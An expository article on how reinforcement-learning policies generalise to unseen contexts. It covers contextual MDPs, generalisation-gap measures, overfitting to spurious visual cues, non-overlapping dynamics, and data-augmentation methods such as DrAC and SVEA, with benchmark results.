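# How learned policies generalise to changed appearance, changed physics and changed required behaviour

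## Policies, contexts and the generalisation gap

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent is usually a program that plays a game or controls a robot. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes and sometimes what it remembers. Engineers often train a policy in one setting, such as a simulator, and use it in another that looks different, obeys slightly different physics or calls for different actions. Generalisation is the extent to which the policy still performs well in the new setting.

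For a long time, the field's most popular benchmarks could not measure the generalisation gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that research on Atari games and on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine usually tests a policy in exactly the environment it was trained in. Policies that score well on such tests often fail after a small change to the environment, and sometimes after only a new random seed.

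### A platform game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of which move, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the character collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

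The state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next, including the positions and speeds of the character and enemies and the shape of the ground. The agent receives only an observation of the state, here a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. A single picture does not show speed, which the agent needs to time its jumps, so Cobbe and colleagues encoded it in two small squares painted in the corner of each picture. Giving the agent several recent frames or a memory serves the same purpose.

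The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. CoinRun's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a coin at step 50 counts for about 95% of its value and a coin at step 500 for about 61%. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. A number called the seed determines each level, and there are 2³² possible seeds, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

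### Contexts, and where they enter

A context is whatever stays fixed within an episode but differs between episodes. In CoinRun the context is the seed; for a walking robot it might be the friction of the floor. The contextual Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the standard way to write down a family of decision problems that differ only in context. Kirk and colleagues, who build on earlier formalisms, define it as a tuple

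M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s | c), p(c)).

S, A, O and C are the sets of possible states, actions, observations and contexts. Each episode begins with a context c drawn from p(c), then a starting state drawn from p(s | c). The context stays fixed throughout the episode. φ(s, c) gives the observation, R(s, c) gives the reward, and T gives the probabilities of the next state given the current state, the context and the action. Each context on its own defines an ordinary decision problem, such as a single level.

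Under this definition, a context can make a difference in four places. The driving cases below follow an example from Kirk and colleagues, and the last two platform-game entries are hypothetical variants.

| Where the context enters | In driving | In a platform game |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, φ | Weather and time of day change what the camera records | A new background or colour scheme |
| Starting state, p(s given c) | The journey begins in another city | A new layout, with enemies in new places |
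| Dynamics, T | A different road surface changes how the car responds | Weaker gravity makes jumps longer |
| Reward, R | The passenger has a different destination | A gem pays and the coin does not |

Layout belongs in the second row because a level's walls are part of its state, even though they never move. Most real changes belong in several rows at once. Snow, for example, changes both the picture and the grip of the tyres.

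Research has not covered the four kinds of variation evenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Ten vary only the observation, compared with one that varies only the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues attribute the imbalance to engineering, since it is easier to redraw a scene or rearrange its objects than to write a simulator with adjustable physics. As a result, there is much more evidence about changed appearance than about changed physics.

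The definition also doesn't specify whether the agent receives the context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) separates policies of the form π(s), which act on the state alone, from policies of the form π(s, c), which also take the context as an input. A context-unaware policy has neither the context nor a history from which to infer it. How much this hurts performance depends on whether the contexts overlap. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines contexts as overlapping if one context-unaware policy can do well in all of them, and as non-overlapping if every such policy does markedly worse than the best policy in at least one.

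### Zero-shot generalisation

To measure generalisation, an experimenter picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, then trains the policy in the training contexts for a fixed amount of experience. Zero-shot generalisation is the policy's performance in the test contexts with no further training.

"No further training" still permits adaptation within an episode, because Kirk and colleagues define a policy as a function of the whole history of the episode so far, including past observations, actions and rewards. They score it by its expected return over a single episode. A policy with memory can therefore respond to what has just happened while the policy itself stays fixed. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) gives the example of a four-legged robot in worlds with different friction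 and gravity. With a few practice runs in a new world, the robot could explore and refine its gait. In the zero-shot setting it has one attempt. It can still use its first few slips to estimate the friction, but any ground it loses while doing so lowers its return.

Kirk and colleagues justify this strict test, even though a deployed system could in principle keep learning, by arguing that current algorithms are often too slow and too unsafe to learn during deployment, so a policy has to be reasonably good from the start. They add that in high-stakes uses someone may have to verify or audit the policy, at some expense, and would have to repeat the work after every update.

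### The gap and its flaws

The usual measure is the generalisation gap. Write R(π, M) for the average return of policy π when contexts come from p(c). Then

gap(π) = R(π, M_train) − R(π, M_test),

where M_train and M_test are the same CMDP restricted to the training and the test contexts.

The generalisation gap can be large when agents train on few contexts. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels of the game CoinRun, then tested them on new levels. With 100 training levels, an agent with a fairly deep neural network scored 99.4 out of 100 on the levels it had practised and 66.6 on new ones, a gap of 32.8. With the same network and 16,000 training levels, the scores were 98.0 and 97.8.

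The gap has two well-known flaws. First, a poor policy can have a small gap. A policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is zero. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained a policy with its observations masked out. It still earned about 5 of a possible 10 in their version of CoinRun, presumably because running to the right is often enough, but it cannot have overfitted to images it never saw. Second, the gap can be misleading even for competent agents. In the earlier CoinRun results, a smaller network with 16,000 training levels had a gap of 1.7 and a test score of 87.6, while the deeper network with only 2,000 levels had a larger gap, 6.9, but a higher test score, 90.9.

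The other flaw is that the test contexts may be harder or easier than the training contexts. CoinRun levels, for example, come in three grades of difficulty. If the training set held mostly easy levels and the test set mostly hard ones, even an agent that had memorised nothing would show a gap. Drawing both sets at random from the same generator largely removes this problem. That isn't possible when the training contexts are simulations and the test context is a real warehouse, so the gap then reflects both failure to generalise and differences in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap reported alongside it. That seems right, though the gap is still useful for showing how well a training score predicts test performance.

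### How far the test contexts lie from the training contexts

A gap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the test contexts differed from the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which some training episodes have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity at 1, and the rest have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction at 1. On a chart of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet where both values are 1.

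A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because it lies on one of those lines and so falls within what training covered. A test with both values at 0.5 is a new combination, because training included low friction and low gravity separately but never varied both at once. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range.

Papers classify the middle case differently. Ndir and colleagues use "interpolation" for tests in which all values fall within the limits of the training values. Applied to each factor separately, that rule would count the new combination as interpolation, although it is plainly a harder test than a point on the line. Factors without an order, such as a choice of colour scheme, have no in-between values, so a test can only use a familiar value in a new combination or a value never seen in training. Kirk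 and colleagues rank the unseen value of an unordered factor as the hardest case. For extrapolation in general, they see no reason to expect a standard policy to get entirely unseen values right without prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions or adaptation during the episode.

Whether a test counts as extrapolation can also depend on how the agent's inputs describe the world. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained models to predict the next observation in one room of a four-room grid, then tested them in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. When the inputs gave the agent's position in global coordinates, prediction errors grew, especially far outside the training range. When the inputs gave distances to nearby obstacles, the errors stayed much more stable. The authors acknowledge that the distance inputs had an advantage by design, since moving a room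 does not alter them. The study is small and concerns predictive models, not policies, but for both, the choice of inputs affects how far the same move takes the agent outside the training range.

### What Procgen can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on generalisation comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 games, including CoinRun, that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2019. The agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode. Both modes then test it on levels drawn from the full distribution, with no further training. The training levels are part of that distribution, but a random draw will almost never select one. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

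Procgen's seeds are convenient, but they make it hard to test one kind of variation at a time. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes levels that can differ in layout, visual appearance and the starting positions of things, all determined by a single seed. If an agent fails on a new level, the background may have confused it, a pit may have been wider than any it had practised on, or an enemy may have stood in an awkward place. The seed doesn't help identify the cause because it is an arbitrary label, so level 201 is no more likely to resemble level 200 than level 9,000. Experimenters can control only the number of training levels. Kirk and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to test one kind of variation must first label the generated levels or take the generator apart, and they prefer environments that generate some details at random but let the experimenter control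 chosen factors. Without that work, a higher Procgen score doesn't prove that a new method made the policy insensitive to appearance, even if it was designed to. The score also doesn't measure generalisation to changed physics or goals, since Kirk and colleagues class Procgen's variation as observation and starting state only.

### Overfitting in a policy

A policy overfits when it relies on features that predict reward in the training contexts but not beyond them. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a clear example in the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where agents were rewarded for moving right through 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. The timer indicates how far along the character should be because the levels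 unfold in nearly the same way each time. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, because these slide backwards as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one that saw the full picture. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, gains of roughly 10%.

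The same paper makes the mechanism exact with a linear policy. Let the best action in state s be Ps, where P is a matrix. The observation has two halves. One is W₁s, with a matrix W₁ that is the same in every level; the other is W₂s, with a matrix W₂ that is new in every level. Each half contains the whole state, so the policy can work out the action from either. Suppose it takes a share α from the first half and 1 − α from the second. In the training level its action is

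αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps,

which is correct for every value of α. Infinitely many policies tie for the best training return, and the return gives no reason to prefer one over another. In a new level the second half arrives through a different matrix, and in general only the policy with α = 1 still acts correctly. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the dependence on the second half, so some gap must remain. Each further training level adds a condition that a policy leaning on the second half has to meet, which helps to explain why more levels shrink the gap.

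Watching a policy play is a poor way to detect the problem. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the researchers added a row of pixels to the top of each Atari frame that showed an expert's most probable move, and trained agents to predict the expert's choice. They trained control agents on frames where those pixels held random values. All the agents reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell from behaviour alone which ones had learned to read the hints.

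## When one behaviour fits every context, and when it does not

In Song and colleagues' linear example, the best action in state s was Ps in every level. Only the observation of the state changed, so a policy could ignore the half that changed without performing worse. But the best action itself changes if a passenger wants to go to the station instead of the airport, or if a mechanic has wired a motor backwards. A policy that acts as before will then be wrong, even if it ignores irrelevant changes in appearance.

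### When only the appearance changes

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalises the case where one behaviour fits every context. They use a platform game with separate controls for the background, lighting, character appearance and other visual features, none of which affects the physics or the rewards.

Write ξ for one choice of visual settings, and O_ξ(o | s) for the probability that the game draws picture o when its state is s. The policy is memoryless, so it chooses an action from the current picture alone, with probabilities π(a | o). Averaging over the pictures that a state can produce gives

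π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s).

Cherepanov and colleagues call π_ξ the induced state policy. It gives the probability of each action given the state alone, not the picture. Suppose a character stands at the edge of a pit, and the policy jumps with probability 0.95 against a black background but only 0.15 against a purple one. If the settings make every background black, the induced probability of jumping is 0.95. If each frame's background is black or purple with equal probability, it is 0.55. The pit and the physics are the same in both cases, but the character falls in more often when the background varies.

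The theorem is that running π on pictures drawn with settings ξ gives exactly the same probabilities, over whole sequences of states and actions, as running π_ξ directly on the states. To see why, break a time step into its parts. The game draws a picture from the state, the policy picks an action from the picture, and the next state follows from the old state and the action. The picture affects the future only through the action, so averaging over pictures changes none of the probabilities, and the match carries over from each step to the next. The returns must then match too:

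J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M),

where J is the expected return, M_ξ is the game as drawn with settings ξ, and M is the underlying game of states, actions and rewards. M is the same for every ξ. A drop in return after a purely visual change is therefore the difference between two state policies in one unchanged decision problem. The same goes for any other measure that depends only on states and actions, such as the distance travelled or whether the character finished the level.

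Cherepanov and colleagues describe the theorem as "purely representational" because it assumes nothing about how good the policy is. The case for invariance also relies on the fact that M, and therefore the best action in each of its states, does not depend on ξ. A policy gains nothing by acting differently when the background turns purple, so the right aim is a policy whose induced state policy stays the same under every ξ. Ordinary image-trained agents fall well short of this aim. Those that Cherepanov and colleagues tested often failed after a change of background or lighting.

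The argument assumes that the picture still shows what the policy needs. If a filter darkens the screen until the pit disappears, jumping is still the best action at the edge, but no policy can tell from the picture where the edge is. A mirrored camera also leaves the best action in each state unchanged, but the same picture can now come from two different states, one where the best move is left and one where it is right. Unless something in the picture shows that it is mirrored, no memoryless policy can be right with both cameras. A policy with memory could find out which camera it has by moving once and checking which way the picture shifts.

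### A push of uncertain strength

Changed physics can alter the best action even when the policy sees the state perfectly. A small example shows how much this matters. An object sits at position s = 1 on a line, and the task is to bring it to 0. A push a moves it to

s′ = s + b·a,

and the cost is the square of the new position. The number b is the context, and the agent cannot observe it. An agent that knew b would push by −1/b and pay nothing. One that does not know b has to choose a single push for all its possible values, at an expected cost of

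E[(1 + ba)²] = 1 + 2a·E[b] + a²·E[b²].

The cost is lowest at a = −E[b]/E[b²], where it equals 1 − E[b]²/E[b²]. The table gives the results for three pairs of equally likely values of b.

| Possible values of b | Best single push | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 1.2 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 or 1.8 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| +1 or −1 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving the object alone always gives a loss of 1. When b is 0.8 or 1.2, one compromise push removes 96% of that loss, and knowing b would reduce it only a little further. When b is +1 or −1, the right push is −1 in one context and +1 in the other, and the best compromise is to do nothing, which makes no progress in either context.

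Randomising the push does not help. When b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the expected cost of a random push a is 1 + E[a²], which is lowest when a is always 0. More training doesn't help either, although extra levels did in CoinRun, because extra episodes here only give more evidence that the best single push is 0. The generalisation gap would not reveal the failure, since it is zero, as it is for a policy that acts at random.

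### Overlapping and non-overlapping contexts

Benad and colleagues use regret to define overlapping and non-overlapping contexts precisely. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given context. They first rescale returns between fixed low and high values for the environment so that regrets are comparable. A set of contexts is non-overlapping if, for some ε > 0, every context-unaware policy has a regret of at least ε in at least one context. Otherwise the set is overlapping.

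To apply this definition to a single push, suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and reaching the target scores 1. With b = ±1, every push has a regret of at least 1 in one of the two contexts, so the contexts are plainly non-overlapping. With b = 0.8 or 1.2, a push of −1 has a regret of 0.04 in both contexts, and no other push has a smaller worst-case regret. Taken literally, the definition also makes this pair non-overlapping, with ε = 0.04. Few real changes in mass or friction would count as overlapping under so strict a test, because the ideal action nearly always shifts a little.

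Benad and colleagues do not apply the definition so strictly. They call it conceptual, and they classified the environments in their benchmark partly by how well strong context-unaware policies performed and partly by whether the context reverses or swaps the effects of actions. It is more useful to treat overlap as a matter of degree, measured by the regret of the best single policy.

Their everyday example of a non-overlapping change is a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. The user's practised movements all produce the wrong result, and making them more forcefully doesn't help. Engineers meet the same problem when someone reverses a robot's wiring or swaps two of its control channels, or when two parts of a system use different coordinate frames.

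Benad and colleagues prove a short lemma about reversed controls in general. For any memoryless policy π, −π is the policy that always does the opposite. The lemma assumes that running π with reversed controls earns the same return as running −π with normal ones. If normal and reversed controls are equally likely, the average return of π is then the average of what π and −π earn with normal controls. So if a policy and its opposite can never both do well, no memoryless policy can do well on average. This conclusion depends mainly on the condition that a policy and its opposite can never both do well. The condition is reasonable when the task is to reach a target, since reversing every push reverses the progress, but it would fail in a task that rewarded movement in any direction. The lemma covers policies that randomise, but not policies with memory.

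### One policy for many distant goals

Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different proof in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*. The proof also shows how the loss grows with the number of contexts. An agent travels a fixed distance per step, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when it enters a circular goal. The context is the goal's location. A deterministic context-unaware policy must take the same action at the same place in every context.

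Suppose there are N goals, far apart, and the agent starts β steps from each. An agent that knows which goal is live goes straight there, and with a discount factor of γ per step its reward is worth γ^β. A context-unaware agent can do no better than tour the goals one after another. If any two goals are at least d steps apart, it reaches the i-th goal on its tour after at least β + (i − 1)d steps. Averaged over all the goals, the value it obtains as a fraction of the best possible is at most

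(1/N) · (1 − γ^(Nd)) / (1 − γ^d).

As the goals move apart, this fraction falls towards 1/N. With four goals and γ = 0.99, it is 87% when the goals are 10 steps apart, 39% at 100 steps and 25% at 500. With enough goals, spaced far enough apart, even the best context-unaware policy can be arbitrarily poor.

The second half of the theorem covers goals that lie close together. If every goal's centre is within one goal radius of every other's, all the circles share a region, and the policy can head there in every context. This adds at most τ steps, the number needed to cross one radius, so the policy keeps at least γ^τ of the best value, no matter how many goals there are. For a radius of five steps and the same γ, that is 95%. A policy can do better across a thousand contexts than across two if progress in one of the thousand is also progress in the others and the two lack this overlap.

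Beukman and colleagues are mainly interested in changes to the dynamics, but moving the goal changes the reward. To connect the two, they fix the goal and let the context rotate the effect of every action, so that s′ = s + C·a for some rotation C. If the agent measures its position in a frame that rotates with its controls, the rotation disappears from the dynamics and the goal appears to move instead. A half-turn multiplies every action by −1, so this example extends the pushing example with b = ±1 to more dimensions.

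This translation is inexact because it changes what the policy observes. Suppose the policy sees its position on a fixed map and always starts at the same point. Its first step takes it in a different direction under each rotation, so its new position shows which rotation applies. A memoryless policy could use that information, which it would not have in the version with moving goals. The result is therefore best read as Beukman and colleagues present it, as proof that some problems with this property exist and as a guide to intuition about others.

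Their experiments support this intuition. In one simulated task, the policy controls the velocity of a point and receives more reward the closer the point stays to 0. The velocity is the action multiplied by a context c, much as in the pushing example. Beukman and colleagues trained a context-unaware policy with c = 1 and c = 5 and tested it on values from 0 to 10. It did only slightly worse than a policy that received c as an extra input. They then trained on −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested from −10 to 10, and the context-unaware policy failed completely. The simulator was the same both times, so overlap is a property of a set of contexts, not of an environment. The choice of training contexts also matters, since doubling their number did not help when the new ones required opposite actions.

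Beukman and colleagues varied the body mass of a simulated four-legged robot and found that a context-unaware policy could not do well with both light and heavy bodies, although policies that received the mass could. Even when one behaviour fits every context, knowing the context can make that behaviour much quicker to learn. In a pole-balancing task with poles of different lengths, the context-unaware policy eventually matched the others, but it needed more than 600,000 training steps to reach an average reward of 400, while most of the policies that received the context needed fewer than 100,000.

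### What a second push is worth

None of these arguments rules out a policy with memory. If the episode in the push example with b = ±1 lasts for several pushes, with a cost after each, a policy with memory can start by pushing −1. If the object lands on the target, 0, then b is +1 and the task is done. If it lands on 2, then b is −1, and a second push of +2 brings it to 0.

The first push incurs a penalty of 0 or 4, which averages 2, while doing nothing incurs a penalty of 1 per step. Testing is therefore worse than doing nothing over one step, equal over two, and better over ten, where the total penalties are 2 and 10. A gentler first push of −0.1 moves the object to 0.9 or 1.1, which reveals b just as surely with an average penalty of 1.01, and the second push brings it to the target. This works only because the example contains no noise. If the object also jittered by half a unit at each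 step, a push of 0.1 would reveal little, and the agent would have to push harder or test for longer.

No strategy can bring the expected cost of the first step below 1, because the agent has no information about b yet. An agent that knew b from the start would have a cost of 0. Since zero-shot tests score the whole episode, some of the shortfall from the best possible score comes from having to discover b, and better training cannot remove it.

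An agent that always starts at position 1 does not strictly need memory here. After a first push of −1, the object can be at position 2 only if b is −1, so a memoryless policy could push +2 whenever it finds the object there. The position carries the information that memory would otherwise supply, as on the fixed map. This would fail if some episodes began at position 2, because the correct push there would be +2 in one context and −2 in the other. Benad and colleagues make the general point that a hidden context turns a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. The true state is then the pair (s, b), and the policy receives only s.

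### Four situations

In the pushing example so far, the agent cannot see b. Adding a lamp that the agent can see is enough to produce every situation that a change of context can create.

| Situation | In the pushing example | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same behaviour is right everywhere | b is 0.8 or 1.2, and the lamp's colour is random | To ignore the lamp and use one good push |
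| Different behaviour is needed, and the observation shows which | b is +1 when the lamp is green and −1 when it is red | To keep the lamp's colour and act on it |
| Different behaviour is needed, and the context is hidden but can be inferred | b is +1 or −1, there is no lamp, and the agent has many pushes | To test, remember the result and adjust |
| Training does not settle which behaviour is right | In training b was always +1 and the lamp always green; in the test the lamp is red | Some basis for the choice beyond its training return, or a way to explore safely |

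When the lamp shows the context, a memoryless policy can push −1 on green and +1 on red and incur no penalty. When the context is hidden, memory alone is not enough. The agent's actions must reveal the context, the episode must last long enough for the agent to benefit from what it learns, and early mistakes must be reversible. For example, a robot that discovers it is on ice only by falling down a staircase may be too damaged to use that information.

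Hidden and unsettled contexts differ in what training covered. A policy trained with both b = +1 and b = −1 can learn to recognise and respond to each. In the unsettled case, training included only one value of b and one lamp colour. A policy that always pushed −1 earned a perfect score, and so did one that pushed −1 on green and +1 on red. The two policies differ only on red lamps, which never appeared in training, so their training scores tie, as they did for every value of α in Song and colleagues' linear example.

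Whether a policy can observe the context or has to infer it depends on the policy's inputs as well as on the world. A wet floor that is visible to a camera is a hidden context for a robot that has only joint sensors. Removing colour from a policy's images can also turn an observed context into one that the policy has to infer.

### Why no bias helps everywhere

When several policies earn the same training return, something else determines which one is learned, such as the network design, the training procedure or the choice of training data. A preference among policies that fit the training contexts equally well is a bias, in a neutral sense of the word. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any bias can improve generalisation in every setting. They argue that the class of generalisation problems is so broad that a bias which helps in some settings could harm performance in others. They draw an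 analogy with the No Free Lunch theorem, in which Wolpert and Macready showed in 1997 that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, but they do not prove a counterpart for policies.

If the red lamp is decoration and b is still +1, a policy that ignores colour pushes −1 and incurs a loss of 0, while a policy that treats red as a sign of reversed controls pushes +1 and incurs a loss of 4. If the red lamp does mark reversed controls, the two losses swap. A bias towards ignoring colour therefore helps in the first case and harms in the second, and the training episodes fit both equally well. A cautious policy that does nothing on red incurs a loss of 1 in either case, which is a reasonable hedge for someone who does not know which case is real but a poor choice for anyone who knows what the lamp is for.

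Too much invariance does the clearest harm when training has established which behaviour each context requires. If green means b = +1 and red means b = −1, a policy that uses the colour has zero cost. Training it to treat the two colours alike removes its only clue to b, and the expected cost for a single push returns to 1.

A bias towards using context can make a policy depend on irrelevant inputs. Beukman and colleagues gave their pole-balancing policies extra inputs that had no effect on the physics, holding these at 1 during training and switching them to 0 for the test. A policy that took the context as additional inputs alongside the state coped with one irrelevant input, but its performance dropped significantly as they added more, because it had learned to depend on them. A policy that never received those inputs would have been unaffected. In a milder case, Benad and colleagues found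 that a context-unaware policy for a simulated walker did about as well as policies that received or inferred the context.

Real tasks usually mix these situations. A warehouse robot should ignore the colour of the walls, slow down for a spill it can see, and work out the weight of its load from how it accelerates. Training it to behave the same way in every context would help with the walls, but could teach it to drive through the spill.

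## Data augmentation against changes of appearance

A warehouse robot is unlikely to learn to ignore the colour of the walls if they are the same colour in every training image. Data augmentation adds variety by editing the images. It is easy to apply because it needs only a program that alters images, with no new levels or access to the simulator's settings.

### Altered copies with the same target

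Suppose an agent in a platform game stands at the edge of a pit, and training has already shown that it should jump. The training program randomly alters the stored picture of this scene, for example by changing its colours. It then trains the network to match the original picture's target, which may be an action or an estimate of future reward, when given the altered picture. Each time the program reuses the picture, it alters it differently. The network can best fit all these copies by relying on the shape of the pit, which stays the same while the colours change.

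Researchers alter the pictures in many ways. A random shift moves the picture by a few pixels, and a random crop keeps only a window of it. A random convolution passes the picture through a small filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures throughout. A random overlay blends in an unrelated photograph, and colour-cutout covers a rectangle with a random colour.

All of them rely on the same assumption. Write Q(s, a) for the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Here s is the picture, or the last few pictures, that the agent receives. Write f(s, ν) for the altered picture, where ν is the random setting, such as the choice of colours. The assumption is

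Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every s, a and ν.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, call a transformation optimality-invariant if it makes no action better or worse. The old target is then still correct. Recolouring a background usually qualifies, because a purely visual change doesn't alter the decision problem.

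Data augmentation assumes that the training targets stay correct when an image is altered, but the training procedure does not check this. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of mirroring an image. Mirroring is harmless when a network only has to recognise a cat, but in a game it swaps the rewards for moving left and right, so an agent trained on mirrored images with the original targets learns to run the wrong way.

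Augmentation also helps only with changes that resemble the alterations used in training. Hansen and colleagues expect better generalisation when the range of alterations is wide enough to include the change the agent will meet in the test. Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, criticise augmentation for this. If random convolution recolours the agent during training and the test also recolours it, the test lies roughly within the range that training covered. Success on such a test is useful, but it is weak evidence that the policy can cope with new kinds of change.

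### Why the policy ratio breaks

The simplest way to use augmentation is to alter the pictures and leave the learning algorithm alone. Laskin and colleagues did this in 2020 with RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data). Raileanu and colleagues showed that this approach causes a problem in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

PPO lets the agent play for a while with its current policy, π_old, and stores what happened. It then updates the policy several times using the same stored data. As the new policy π moves away from π_old, the data no longer match it, so PPO weights each stored action by a ratio. The core of what it maximises is the average, over actions drawn from π_old, of

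[π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] · A(s, a).

A(s, a) is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1.

RAD puts the altered picture into the top of the fraction but not the bottom, because the agent saw the original picture when it acted. The ratio becomes

π(a | f(s, ν)) / π_old(a | s),

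which compares the policy's responses to two different inputs. Take the earlier example of a policy that jumps at the edge of a pit with probability 0.95 against a black background and 0.15 against a purple one. Suppose its only other action is to keep running. If the agent acted on the black picture and training uses the purple one, the ratio is 0.16 for jumping and 17 for running, although the policy has not changed at all. PPO has a safeguard that limits the effect of ratios outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2. But the safeguard does not limit a high ratio on an action that turned out badly, so one fatal run into the pit would count 17 times as much as it should. The update would push in a sensible direction, away from running, but its size would have nothing to do with how far the policy had moved.

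Raileanu and colleagues repaired this with an algorithm called DrAC, for data-regularised actor-critic. An actor-critic algorithm learns a policy, the actor, together with a value function V(s), the critic, which estimates the return from each state. DrAC computes the PPO objective on the original pictures only, so the ratio is correct again. The altered pictures appear in two separate penalties:

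G_π = KL[π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s, ν))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²

The first uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the policy gives each action the same probability for both pictures, and about 1.6 in the example of the pit. The second penalty is the squared difference between the two value estimates. DrAC maximises

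J = J_PPO − α_r (G_π + G_V),

where the number α_r sets how much weight the penalties receive. The agent can still learn the task from ordinary pictures, and the penalties carry over what it learns to the altered ones.

In Procgen's easy mode, with PPO's average test score set to 100, RAD scored 131 and DrAC scored 138. DrAC scored 127 when it penalised only the policy and 115 when it penalised only the value function. These were among the best Procgen results in 2020. The RAD and DrAC figures use the best of eight transformations for each game, but DrAC still scored 133 with cropping in every game.

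RAD's score suggests that the faulty ratio does less damage on average than one might expect from the argument, although Raileanu and colleagues show cases in which naive augmentation kept PPO from learning a good policy. DrAC also raised the average training score, to 120, so part of its advantage came from learning the training levels better. As with any Procgen score, it is unclear how much of the rest came from ignoring appearance.

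### Keeping the value targets steady

Many agents that control simulated robots learn Q itself. For each stored step, the algorithm forms a target from the reward r and the estimated value of the next state s′,

y = r + γ · max Q_target(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and Q_target is a slowly updated copy of the network. It then adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves towards y. The targets come from the network's own estimates, so errors can feed on themselves.

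DrQ (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) applies random shifts to both the current state s and the next state s′. Small shifts make learning faster. Hansen and colleagues found that stronger alterations often make it slower or unstable, for two reasons. First, the target for the same step varies if the network values the next state at 8 in the original picture but anywhere from 3 to 11 in recoloured copies. Second, a network that sees only altered pictures may struggle to learn even the training task.

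Their remedy, SVEA, keeps augmentation out of the targets. It computes y from the original next picture and asks the network to predict that one number from both versions of the current picture:

L = α · (Q(s, a) − y)² + β · (Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)².

Hansen and colleagues usually set α and β to 0.5. When the algorithm has a separate policy network, it trains that network only on the original pictures. The policy still benefits because it shares Q's encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into a shorter list of numbers. The loss above makes those numbers less sensitive to appearance.

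SODA (soft data augmentation), which Hansen and Wang published earlier in 2021, goes further and trains both the policy and the value function only on ordinary pictures. It uses altered pictures only in a separate, auxiliary loss, which trains the encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same list of numbers as the original. An auxiliary loss can pull the encoder in a different direction from the main task, and Hansen and colleagues present SVEA as a way to avoid having to choose an auxiliary loss.

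They compared these methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, or DMControl, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or balancing a pole on a cart. Each agent trained in one fixed scene and was then tested with randomised colours or a video background. The table shows each method's average return over five tasks, where the maximum is 1,000.

| Method | Alteration in training | Return with new colours | Return with video backgrounds |
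|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Crop | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | Shift | 603 | 578 |
| SODA | Random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | Overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA | Overlay | 889 | 848 |

The choice of alteration matters as much as the choice of method. Random convolution recolours the picture, and agents trained with it did well when the colours changed but lost 200 points or more when a video played behind the figure. Overlays, which put unrelated photographs into the training pictures, prepared agents for both tests. RAD and DrQ use crops and shifts, which do not change colours, so their low scores are unsurprising.

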